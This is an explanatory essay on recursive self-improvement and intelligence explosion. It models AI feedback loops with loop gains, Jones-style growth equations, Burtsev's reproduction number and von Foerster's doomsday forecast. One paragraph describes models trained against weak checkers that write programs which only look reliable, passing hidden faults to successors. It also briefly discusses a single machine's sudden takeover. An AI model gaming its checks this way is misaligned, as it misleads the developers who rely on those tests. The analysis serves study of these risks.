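| Falls, as 1/I | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises, in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. With falling recalcitrance, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months, and the times in that row match those Thorstad reports from Bostrom's own model. With recalcitrance that rises in proportion to I, growth becomes linear. The first doubling takes between 7 and 16 months in all three cases, so it would be hard to tell the cases apart from the first doubling alone.

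The feedback is positive in every row, including the last. If recalcitrance still rose in proportion to I but people worked alone, the thousandfold increase would take about a million years. The system's help cuts this to about 2,150 years without producing an explosion.

Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance relies on the history of computing. He supposed that the capacity of systems doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. If constant effort keeps producing larger absolute improvements, recalcitrance is falling. Thorstad rejects both the doubling and the constant effort. Intelligence has not doubled along with transistor counts, and effort has grown greatly. Economists estimate that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971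 and 2014.

Bostrom also expected improvements from larger datasets, more hardware and better brain emulations. Thorstad accepts that these are likely to help but sees no reason to think they would keep recalcitrance low for long enough. This removes much of the support for the first row of the table without establishing the third, since recalcitrance could, for example, rise for chips and stay constant for software.

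In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", frames the problem in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its thinking to make improvements that let it think more. Suppose that a system spends 100 hours redesigning itself and gains the equivalent of 110 extra hours of work, which it spends on the next redesign. At the same rate of return, the next round yields 121 hours. If the first 100 hours had yielded only 90, the next round would yield 81. The return per hour is the loop gain. The framing is useful because it focuses on the return from each hour of work, which may differ for faster hardware, better algorithms and additional copies. Yudkowsky presented the size of these returns as an open problem.

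### What travels round the loop

An AI system contributes to the next one through something concrete, such as a file, a discovery or money, rather than by passing on intelligence directly. Ord mentions early examples in which AI helped find better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. The table lists the main routes, including some that do not require the AI to do research.

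| What returns | How it reaches a later system |
|---|---|
| Training data | Developers train the successor on text or solutions that the current system produced |
| Weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns | The successor starts from the current system's weights instead of from random numbers |
| Agent code, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions | The current system rewrites the program, and the successor runs on the new version |
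| Research results | Developers adopt a training method that the current system found or tested |
| Chip designs | The successor trains or runs on processors that the current system helped to design |
| Revenue | The developer spends customers' payments on computing power and staff |

These routes differ in strength and delay. A system can rewrite agent code and use the new version the same day, while a new chip must first be manufactured. Copying weights preserves ability without increasing it, much as von Neumann's machine could pass on its instruction unchanged. All the routes contribute to the capability of the next system, so their gains combine like those of the loops through population in Maruyama's city. Several weak routes could together make a strong loop if their delays are not too different.

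Revenue can create a feedback loop that doesn't depend on Good's premise about machines that design machines. A model that writes excellent advertisements but can't do research may still earn enough from customers to pay for the computing power and human researchers needed to build a better successor. A company's rapid growth is therefore poor evidence for Good's argument, even when that growth results from a feedback loop.

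### Where the loop begins and ends

Some critics accept that improvements can feed back but doubt that the feedback loop lies within the machine. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon bring little benefit. He later defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience, a definition that Thorstad cites.

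Benthall reaches a similar conclusion by analysing prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
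- It can obtain better data, but the data have to come from outside.

So a system that only rewrote its own algorithms would eventually stop improving, and further progress would depend on hardware and data.

A limit exists, but the argument says only that systems will "eventually" reach it. Benthall does not show how far existing systems are from that limit, and he says himself that the argument is not decisive. An AI system's surroundings also matter less for some kinds of work. A system that studies how to train neural networks can run an experiment on a computer and collect the result without needing a body or a childhood. It does need computing time, so getting each new piece of data still uses resources from its environment.

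The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that progress consists mostly of many small improvements by many firms, which buy from and learn from one another, so no single project is likely to improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI across the economy leads to a further improvement of 1.1 per cent in the next cycle, and that a typical firm owes 0.2 points of this to its own work and 0.9 to the work of other firms. A firm that cut itself off from the others would have a loop gain of 0.2 and soon stall, while the economy as a whole would have a loop gain of 1.1 and accelerate. Hanson's objection therefore counts more against a sudden takeover by one machine than against an intelligence explosion in general.

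Someone who expects a local explosion could reply that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could do the other firms' thinking itself. But it would still need their mines, factories and power stations.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He compares a completely closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. AI agents are usually copies of the same trained model, and Salvaggio expects such copies to converge on similar tasks and ideas unless something supplies variety. He also emphasises that a loop needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse. Recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to training on problems whose answers a program can check, and success on these does not imply equal progress on problems a program can't check.

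A feedback loop amplifies whatever goes round it, which may not be the quality anyone wanted. Arguments for an intelligence explosion tend to obscure this. When a microphone feeds back, the speaker's words disappear into a single tone. Similarly, an AI system could produce ever more code, or ever longer answers, without getting better at designing AI.

Salvaggio's criticism applies mainly to closed loops, and recursive self-improvement need not be closed. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. He also includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new ones. In an AI laboratory, new information comes in when researchers choose problems, users report failures and experiments produce unexpected results. A wider boundary puts more of these contributions inside the loop.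 The loop gain can therefore be very different for a model's own files, a laboratory and a whole economy, and the claim that "AI is improving itself" means little unless we know which of them it concerns.

### Error correction inside amplification

The process that trains an AI model is mostly negative feedback. A program compares the model's output with a desired output and calculates a number called the loss, which is higher when the match is worse. It then makes a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The corrections accumulate in the weights, as they do in Maxwell's true governor, so the error can keep shrinking. Training can also overshoot, as a badly adjusted governor does, and engineers avoid this by making these changes smaller.

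Positive feedback can arise between training runs. Suppose a model's design limits its score to 100, and training raises the score from 0 to 50, then to 75, then to 88. This inner loop has negative feedback, which shrinks the distance between the score and the limit. The finished model then helps its developers find a design with a limit of 110. The next model helps them find one with a limit of 122, and the one after that, a design with a limit of 136. Each increase in the limit is about a fifth larger than the last, so this outer loop has positive feedback with a gain of 1.2.

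Whether feedback counts as positive or negative can also depend on the variable. Salvaggio describes training on checkable problems, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to a correct answer more likely. The feedback is negative for the number of wrong answers, which falls. But it is positive for the frequency of a successful style of reasoning, because as the style becomes more common it earns more rewards and becomes more common still, until it has displaced most of the alternatives.

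The inner loop can correct only the errors that its loss or checker detects. For example, a checker might accept any program that passes ten tests, even one that fails in other situations. Training will reduce failures on those tests, but the resulting model may write programs that only look reliable. If developers then use that model to write part of the software that trains and checks its successor, the hidden faults enter the next run, where the new checker may miss even more of them.

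## When a positive feedback loop sustains its own acceleration

The feedback loop from one AI model to the next can die away or run away, depending on whether its gain is below or above one. The first nuclear reactor shows how sharp that boundary can be and how much the speed of a runaway depends on delay.

### Fermi's reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his team started a reactor in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's Stagg Field. The reactor was a pile of alternating layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is the multiplication factor, which is the pile's loop gain. Fermi had calculated that the factor would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers.

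With 57 layers in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each of the early pulls, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. A few uranium atoms always split spontaneously, and a loop with a gain below one multiplies such a steady disturbance by 1/(1 − g), which is about 1,667 when g is 0.9994. At 3.25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and said, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The gain was now 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000 times stronger, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

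At a factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Since doubling took two minutes, each round took about a tenth of a second, which is slow for neutrons. Most neutrons leave the splitting atom at once, but about 0.65 per cent emerge later, as the fragments decay. Without these delayed neutrons, the factor would have been about 0.994 and the reaction would have died away, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. Above a factor of about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction, and it would have grown much too fast for anyone to push the rod back in.

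Eliezer Yudkowsky told this story in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, during his debate with Hanson. A pile with 57 layers looks much like one with 56, but expecting them to behave alike would have endangered the university. He left readers to apply this to AI. The natural conclusion is that a small increase in a system's ability to improve itself could completely change how it behaves, even if many earlier increases had made little difference.

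Yudkowsky called the analogy with nuclear fission inexact. Every fission is like every other, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so a self-improving AI has to keep finding new improvements. He thought one could still ask how many further improvements an average improvement triggers.

One reader objected that the story established nothing Hanson would have disputed, since Fermi could use a precise model to work out which layer mattered and Yudkowsky had no such model for AI. The objection is fair, because the reactor shows that a loop can have a sharp threshold, but not that AI research has one nearby. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* similarly argues that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the reaction in advance, and that nobody can model AI nearly as well.

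The comparison can also mislead, because the radiation in Fermi's reactor grew at a constant rate, doubling every two minutes throughout its 16,000-fold rise. For the growth rate to rise, the radiation would have had to increase the multiplication factor itself. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* considers the possibility that some unknown effect raised the factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the radiation grew. An intelligence explosion needs an effect of this kind, in which growth raises the rate of growth.

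### From growth to acceleration

Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with a single equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

Ȧ = kA^r.

A is some measure of capability, and Ȧ is its rate of change. The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent r is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1 per cent.

To find out when a lead grows, imagine two projects that follow this equation, one of which is ahead by a small amount d. The leader progresses faster by k(A + d)^r − kA^r. For small d this is very nearly

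rate of change of d = krA^(r−1) × d.

If r is above 0, the right-hand side is positive and the lead grows. The feedback is then positive in the cybernetic sense, because it enlarges a deviation. If r is 0, the lead stays the same, and if r is negative, it shrinks.

But A is growing as well. Dividing both sides by d gives the lead's percentage growth rate, krA^(r−1), which is r times A's percentage growth rate. The lead therefore grows in proportion to A^r, and as a share of A it changes in proportion to A^(r−1). So a relative lead grows only if r is above 1.

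The growth rate of A follows the same power, because dividing the original equation by A gives

Ȧ/A = kA^(r−1).

A relative lead therefore grows exactly when growth accelerates. When r is between 0 and 1, an engineer who calls the feedback positive and an economist who says growth is slowing can both be right about the same process.

The table compares three such processes. Each starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, and each has a rival that starts 1 per cent ahead. The lead and growth-rate columns give the values when A reaches 100.

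| r | Lead | Lead as a share of A | Growth rate | First doubling of A | Second doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% a year | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 10% a year | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 25% a year | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |

With r = 0.5, the lead grows tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but shrinks relative to capability. Capability keeps rising, though each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, growth is exponential, as in Fermi's reactor. With r = 1.2, the rival's relative lead and the growth rate both rise to two and a half times their starting values. Mathematically, any constant r above 1 also takes A to infinity at a finite date. As with Bostrom's formula, the first doublings differ too little between the cases to show clearly which one applies.

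### When AI does the research

The exponent r combines at least two effects, since better AI speeds up research but also leaves harder problems to solve. Ord separates them using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

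The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to parallel effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers would make progress only 1.62 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0 and a fixed staff, efficiency would grow by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency reduces the percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent. In agriculture, as with Moore's law, steady growth has required ever more research effort.

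If the staff is fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so human researchers in constant numbers can't sustain an acceleration. The result changes if AI systems do the research. Their total labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = CA.

Doubling A now doubles the research workforce without any new chips. Substituting CA for L gives

Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β),

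and so, with C fixed,

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, r is 0.5 for a fixed human staff and 1.2 for an AI staff, as shown in the first and last rows of the table. With an AI staff, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.62 because the workforce is larger and by 0.71 because ideas are harder to find, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent.

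Ord points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, since A measures how much work the AI does rather than how intelligent it is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Some authors use r for a different quantity, λ/β. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for the "returns to research effort". Progress fades if this r is below one, continues at the same rate if it equals one, and accelerates if it is higher. Both versions of r are above one exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.4. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, they are 0.8 and 0.5. From here on, r means Ord's exponent, and λ/β is the return on research. A return of 1.4 means each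 doubling of all the research done so far doubles efficiency 1.4 times.

The substitution L = CA assumes that AI can do all of the research, and that enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the second assumption implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

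Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research output. At Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks can substitute for one another, an AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output to at most about six times what people could produce alone, however many copies were running. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each gets less.

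Each kind of progress has its own return on research:

- For efficiency, the return is λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency from a 1 per cent advance in AI technology.
- For capability, it is λμ/((1 − s)β), where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, and s measures how well tasks can replace one another, from 0 (not at all) to just under 1.

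Growth accelerates over the long run only if the returns on capability and efficiency are both above one. A return of 3 on capability would not make up for a return of 0.9 on efficiency.

In the model, full automation is not enough for acceleration, because λ may still be smaller than β. It is also not necessary, since growth in Tadepalli's model can accelerate without AI ever taking over every task, as long as the part left to people shrinks fast enough.

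### Burtsev's reproduction number

The return on research compares two opposing effects of the same advance. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes a similar comparison for a whole research organisation, including its people, computers and procedures. The result is a reproduction number, similar in spirit to the one epidemiologists use for the number of people an infected person goes on to infect:

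R = χa/σ.

Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 10 per cent adds about 0.1 to the score, whether the tasks cost a million dollars before or only a thousand. The terms in the formula are:

- a, the recursive gain. It measures how much an increase in capability could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
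- χ (chi), the operational closure. It is the fraction of that potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach a successor system.
- σ (sigma), the hardness of the frontier. It measures how much the same increase in capability lowers the productivity of further research, because the easier improvements are gone.

Suppose a laboratory's research tasks become 10 per cent cheaper. If a is 1.5, this could make later research about 15 per cent more productive. If χ is 0.8, the actual gain is about 12 per cent. If σ is 1, the next improvements are about 10 per cent harder to make. R is then 1.2, and the gain grows from cycle to cycle. If more of the AI's work failed its tests and χ fell to 0.6, R would be 0.9 and the gain would shrink with each cycle.

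Operational closure differs from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where people review every result, if they review quickly and adopt what works. It is low even in a fully autonomous system if most of the results fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

R crosses one at the same point as r. To see this, let x be the natural logarithm of A. The rate of change of x is the growth rate Ȧ/A, and the Jones equation with AI labour becomes

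rate of change of x = constant × e^(λx) × e^(−βx).

The λ term is the help AI gives to research and corresponds to χa. The β term is the growing difficulty and corresponds to σ. R is therefore λ/β, the return on research. Equal steps in x are equal percentage steps in A, so a lead in x grows only if the relative lead in A grows. Burtsev's version is more general because χ, a and σ can all change as capability rises.

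Burtsev also includes a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement and the gain in research productivity it produces. A delay can make a stable system unstable in a negative loop, but it does not change the threshold in this positive loop. Any lead eventually grows if R is above one and fades if R is below one, however long the delay.

The delay does limit the speed. Even with very fast research, a lead can multiply by R only about once per cycle, so its growth rate approaches

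(ln R)/τ.

Burtsev takes half a year as a plausible cycle length. With R = 1.2, the limit is then 0.36 a year, and a lead doubles in 1.9 years at best. With R = 2, the limit is 1.39 a year, and a lead can double every six months. More staff or more chips can bring a laboratory closer to the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise it. These figures describe the growth of a small lead over the path that capability would otherwise have taken. Capability itself may be growing faster or slower.

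### Why fast progress is poor evidence

Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a loop amplifies itself. It isn't sufficient because a laboratory can progress faster by spending more. If it doubles its research effort, it finds improvements faster but also uses up the easy ones faster. Both rates rise equally, so R stays the same in the basic model. A laboratory with enormous resources could halve the cost of its research tasks every few months with an R of only 0.5.

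Rapid progress isn't necessary either, because a loop above the threshold can start very slowly. Suppose R is 1.2, σ is 1 and the cycle takes half a year, but research costs fall by only 18 per cent a year. In Burtsev's equation, a lead then grows by less than 4 per cent a year and takes about 19 years to double. Over two or three years, nobody could distinguish this growth from ordinary progress.

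Burtsev's simulations show how much a loop can achieve without running away. He assumes that capability has a fixed limit and that research gets harder as capability approaches it. He calls the point halfway to the limit artificial general intelligence and the point four fifths of the way there artificial superintelligence. Closure starts at a half and rises with capability. Only the recursive gain, a, differs between the runs.

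| Recursive gain a | Highest R reached | Time to the halfway point | Time to the four-fifths point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 years | 96 years |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 years | 74.1 years |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 years | 24.7 years |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 years | 11.1 years |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 years | 5.0 years |

With a gain of 0.5, R stays well below one, but the loop still helps capability reach the four-fifths point 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, R starts at 0.75, rises just above one for a while, and falls back below one well before the halfway point. This episode is brief and barely visible, but it leaves capability permanently ahead of where it would have been. In every run with feedback, R falls towards zero as capability nears the limit, although a new research approach could move the limit and start another episode.

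These dates depend on values Burtsev assumed, so they are not forecasts. He set the speed without feedback so that the halfway point would come in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour. He had no direct measurements of a, χ or σ for real laboratories.

### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

In practice an improvement can return to AI research by several routes, each with several steps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rule for combining them. They draw a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. Each arrow carries an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input. The rule has three steps:

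1. Multiply the elasticities along each route by which the efficiency of algorithms, A, affects its own rate of improvement, Ȧ.
2. Add up the results for all the routes.
3. Compare the total with one.

If the total is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises. If it equals one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs, which the authors call self-sustaining acceleration.

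This resembles the arithmetic for Maruyama's city, where we multiply the numbers along each loop and add the results, but here the last arrow leads to a rate of improvement and every number is a percentage response. In the Jones equation with AI labour, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through AI researchers contributes λ, so the total, r, is 1 + λ − β.

In the basic version of the model, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones by two routes. The first is direct; suppose its elasticity is 0.5. The second is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5 per cent. The core loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5,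 or 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Because the total is below 1, growth slows down. If a 1 per cent rise in capability instead sped up algorithmic progress by 0.8 per cent, the total would be 1.14 and growth would accelerate.

The rule removes part of Chalmers's difficulty with measuring intelligence. Squaring every capability score would double the arrow into capability and halve the arrow out of it, so their product would stay the same. Researchers still have to measure how improvements in algorithms affect later research, but the answer doesn't depend on which of these two scales they use for capability.

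The total can change as AI improves. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process makes training 1.33 times as efficient overall, but even if the process needed no computing power, training would only be twice as efficient. Further improvements to the process therefore have a weaker effect on overall efficiency, until the loop stops accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

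The loop can also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the world, because it requires only that AI gets better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. An AI that became steadily better at speeding up training code might remain mediocre at running a hospital, and most people would then hardly notice the acceleration.

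### Loops that run away only together

Adding up the feedback routes works when only one quantity accumulates. If there are several laboratories, or if software and computing power both accumulate, each quantity affects the growth of the others. Whether the whole system amplifies itself then depends on the dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which every quantity grows per round once their proportions are stable.

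Two hypothetical laboratories have the same cycle time. After one cycle, an improvement in either laboratory leads to a further improvement there that is 0.7 times as large, so each laboratory alone would be well below the threshold. But researchers read one another's papers and change jobs, so the original improvement also leads to one in the other laboratory that is 0.4 times as large. The table shows the effects of an improvement of size 1 that starts in laboratory A.

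| Cycle | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |

The total grows by a tenth each cycle, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. Laboratory A's improvement first shrinks from 1 to 0.65, then grows again as gains come back from laboratory B. If A learned nothing from B, the eigenvalue would be only 0.7, however much B learned from A, because no gains would return to A.

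The example supports Hanson's point that progress may depend more on exchange between firms than on any single firm. Burtsev reaches a similar result by simulating three laboratories. In one simulation they share little, and the leading laboratory starts at the threshold. In another they share a great deal, but each starts below the threshold and all put in 20 per cent less effort. The laboratories that share more cover the distance between the two marked points in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for those that share little. Burtsev chose all of these figures himself, so they show only that sharing can matter more than effort. The simulations also suggest that a regulator who checked each laboratory separately could find them all below the threshold and miss that the group was above it.

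The calculations so far mostly held computing power fixed, which leaves out the loop through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include it by letting computing power and data grow with economic output, either the revenue of one company or the output of a whole economy. They assume that a 1 per cent rise in output raises investment in each by 1 per cent. In their model, acceleration then sustains itself if three contributions add up to more than one. The elasticities in this table are invented to show the calculation.

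| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms → more capable AI → faster algorithmic progress | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 | 0.6 |
| More capable AI → more revenue → more computing power and data for training → more capable AI | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Better algorithms → more capable AI → more revenue → more computing power for research → faster algorithmic progress | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 | 0.2 |

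Dividing by 0.5 compares each route with the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as dividing by β does in the return on research. No single route reaches one, but together they total 1.1, which is enough for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. The total exceeds one exactly when the dominant eigenvalue does, but the two numbers generally differ (the eigenvalue here is about 1.05).

Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that a feedback loop through company revenue already operates. Its strength is harder to judge because AI laboratories get most of their money from investors, so their spending depends on what investors expect a better model to earn. Spending can rise before revenue does, or fall while revenue is still growing.

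The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, this happens with full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere.

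The economic loop is much slower than the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues note, better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the software loop can pass the threshold only with the economic loop's help, growth can accelerate only as fast as new computing power arrives, much as delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction in Fermi's reactor could grow. If the software loop later became strong enough to pass the threshold by itself, the supply of new chips would no longer limit the acceleration in this way.

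## The shape of accelerating growth and the time each cycle takes

If a feedback loop is strong enough to make growth accelerate, the growth can take several mathematical forms, only some of which reach infinity. The table compares four growth laws. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Growth | Rate of change of A | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years | 20 years | Time for each doubling |
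|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3 | 10, 20, 40 years … |
| Exponential | 0.1A | 1.11 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | always 6.9 years |
| Doubly exponential | 0.1A(1 + ln A) | 1.11 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 595 | 5.3, 3.4, 2.6 years … |
| Hyperbolic | 0.1A² | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no value | 5, 2.5, 1.25 years … |

Doubly exponential growth is an exponential inside another exponential, here e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) after t years. After one year, the last three rows agree to within 1 per cent. After ten years, the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the other three curves continue past that date. Ord uses "singular growth" for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model.

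The equation Ȧ = kA^r gives singular growth whenever r is above 1. Take r = 1.2, the value for an AI research staff with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and let k be 1 a year and A start at 1. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/A^1.2. Adding up these times from 1 to infinity gives the end date:

∫ dA/A^1.2 = 1/0.2 = 5 years.

After t years, A is (5/(5 − t))⁵. It reaches 3,125 after four years, 100,000 after four and a half, and about 380 million five weeks before the end date. In general, the end date is 1/((r − 1)k) years from the start, so it moves to 50 years if k is 0.1, and to 100 years if k is 1 but r is 1.01.

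Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is only that a hyperbola may describe much of the rise better than an exponential does, until some factor the model leaves out begins to dominate.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people rather than machines. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They predicted that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the article.

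Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students supposed that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better, which improves living conditions, which makes the population grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which amounts to an r of about 2. Then they fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

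N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The fraction 0.87 of a year gives 13 November, though the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that later writers often drop it, as *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* does. The rule is then that the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed.

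Estimates of the end date also seemed to be converging. The three researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The forecast did well for a while. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* points out that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the end date. *Another Doomsday?* says the population fell behind from about 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?* says it departed from the forecast around 2000. These dates are closer than they look, because a curve and the data have to separate for some years before anyone can see the gap.

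After that the gap became enormous. The formula gives 5.6 billion people for the start of 1994 and 179 billion for November 2025. On 13 November 2026, the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

The loop had weakened long before the total population fell back to the curve. The population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the article appeared, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian retelling of a feature in *Popular Science*. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly under half its 1960 level. But the formula predicted growth of only 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, and the real population was growing faster than that, so it rose above the curve and stayed there for decades. Anyone comparing only the totals with the curve would have thought the loop was intact for thirty years after the population's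 growth rate began to fall.

A good fit shows that a loop has been running, but it doesn't show that every link will hold. Here the link from better living conditions to faster population growth failed. Technology kept improving, but families got smaller. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this broke a loop in which more people had produced more technology, and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. If so, forecasters should watch whether money buys useful research rather than whether some total still follows its curve.

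The formula was bound to fail even with large families, because by November 2025 it required about two births a year from every woman and girl alive. A human generation takes well over a decade, whatever the size of the population, and the equation doesn't account for this.

Later data also make the original fit look less impressive. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the pattern with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that the population first grew exponentially and very slowly, then somewhat faster than exponentially, and entered its hyperbolic phase only around 1700. According to his talk *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, extending that phase gives an infinite population in 2030. The two end dates are only about three years apart, though the second fit used 65 more years of data. Their agreement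 is evidently weak evidence about whether growth will continue to that point.

The article seems to have been more than a blunder. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population and used it to make a point. MacEachern notes that he had trained as a magician and never quite revealed the trick. He even wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the article tongue-in-cheek and takes its real subject to be regulation, since it ends by proposing a "people-stat" to hold the population steady.

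### Machines that shorten their own development

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) worked out how fast computing might improve once computers could do computer science. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the research community stays the same size. If artificial scientists double that community, the next halving takes two years.

Let c be the size of the community, with 1 for the human one, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. If R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, then

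rate of change of c = Rx,

growth rate of x = 0.173c,

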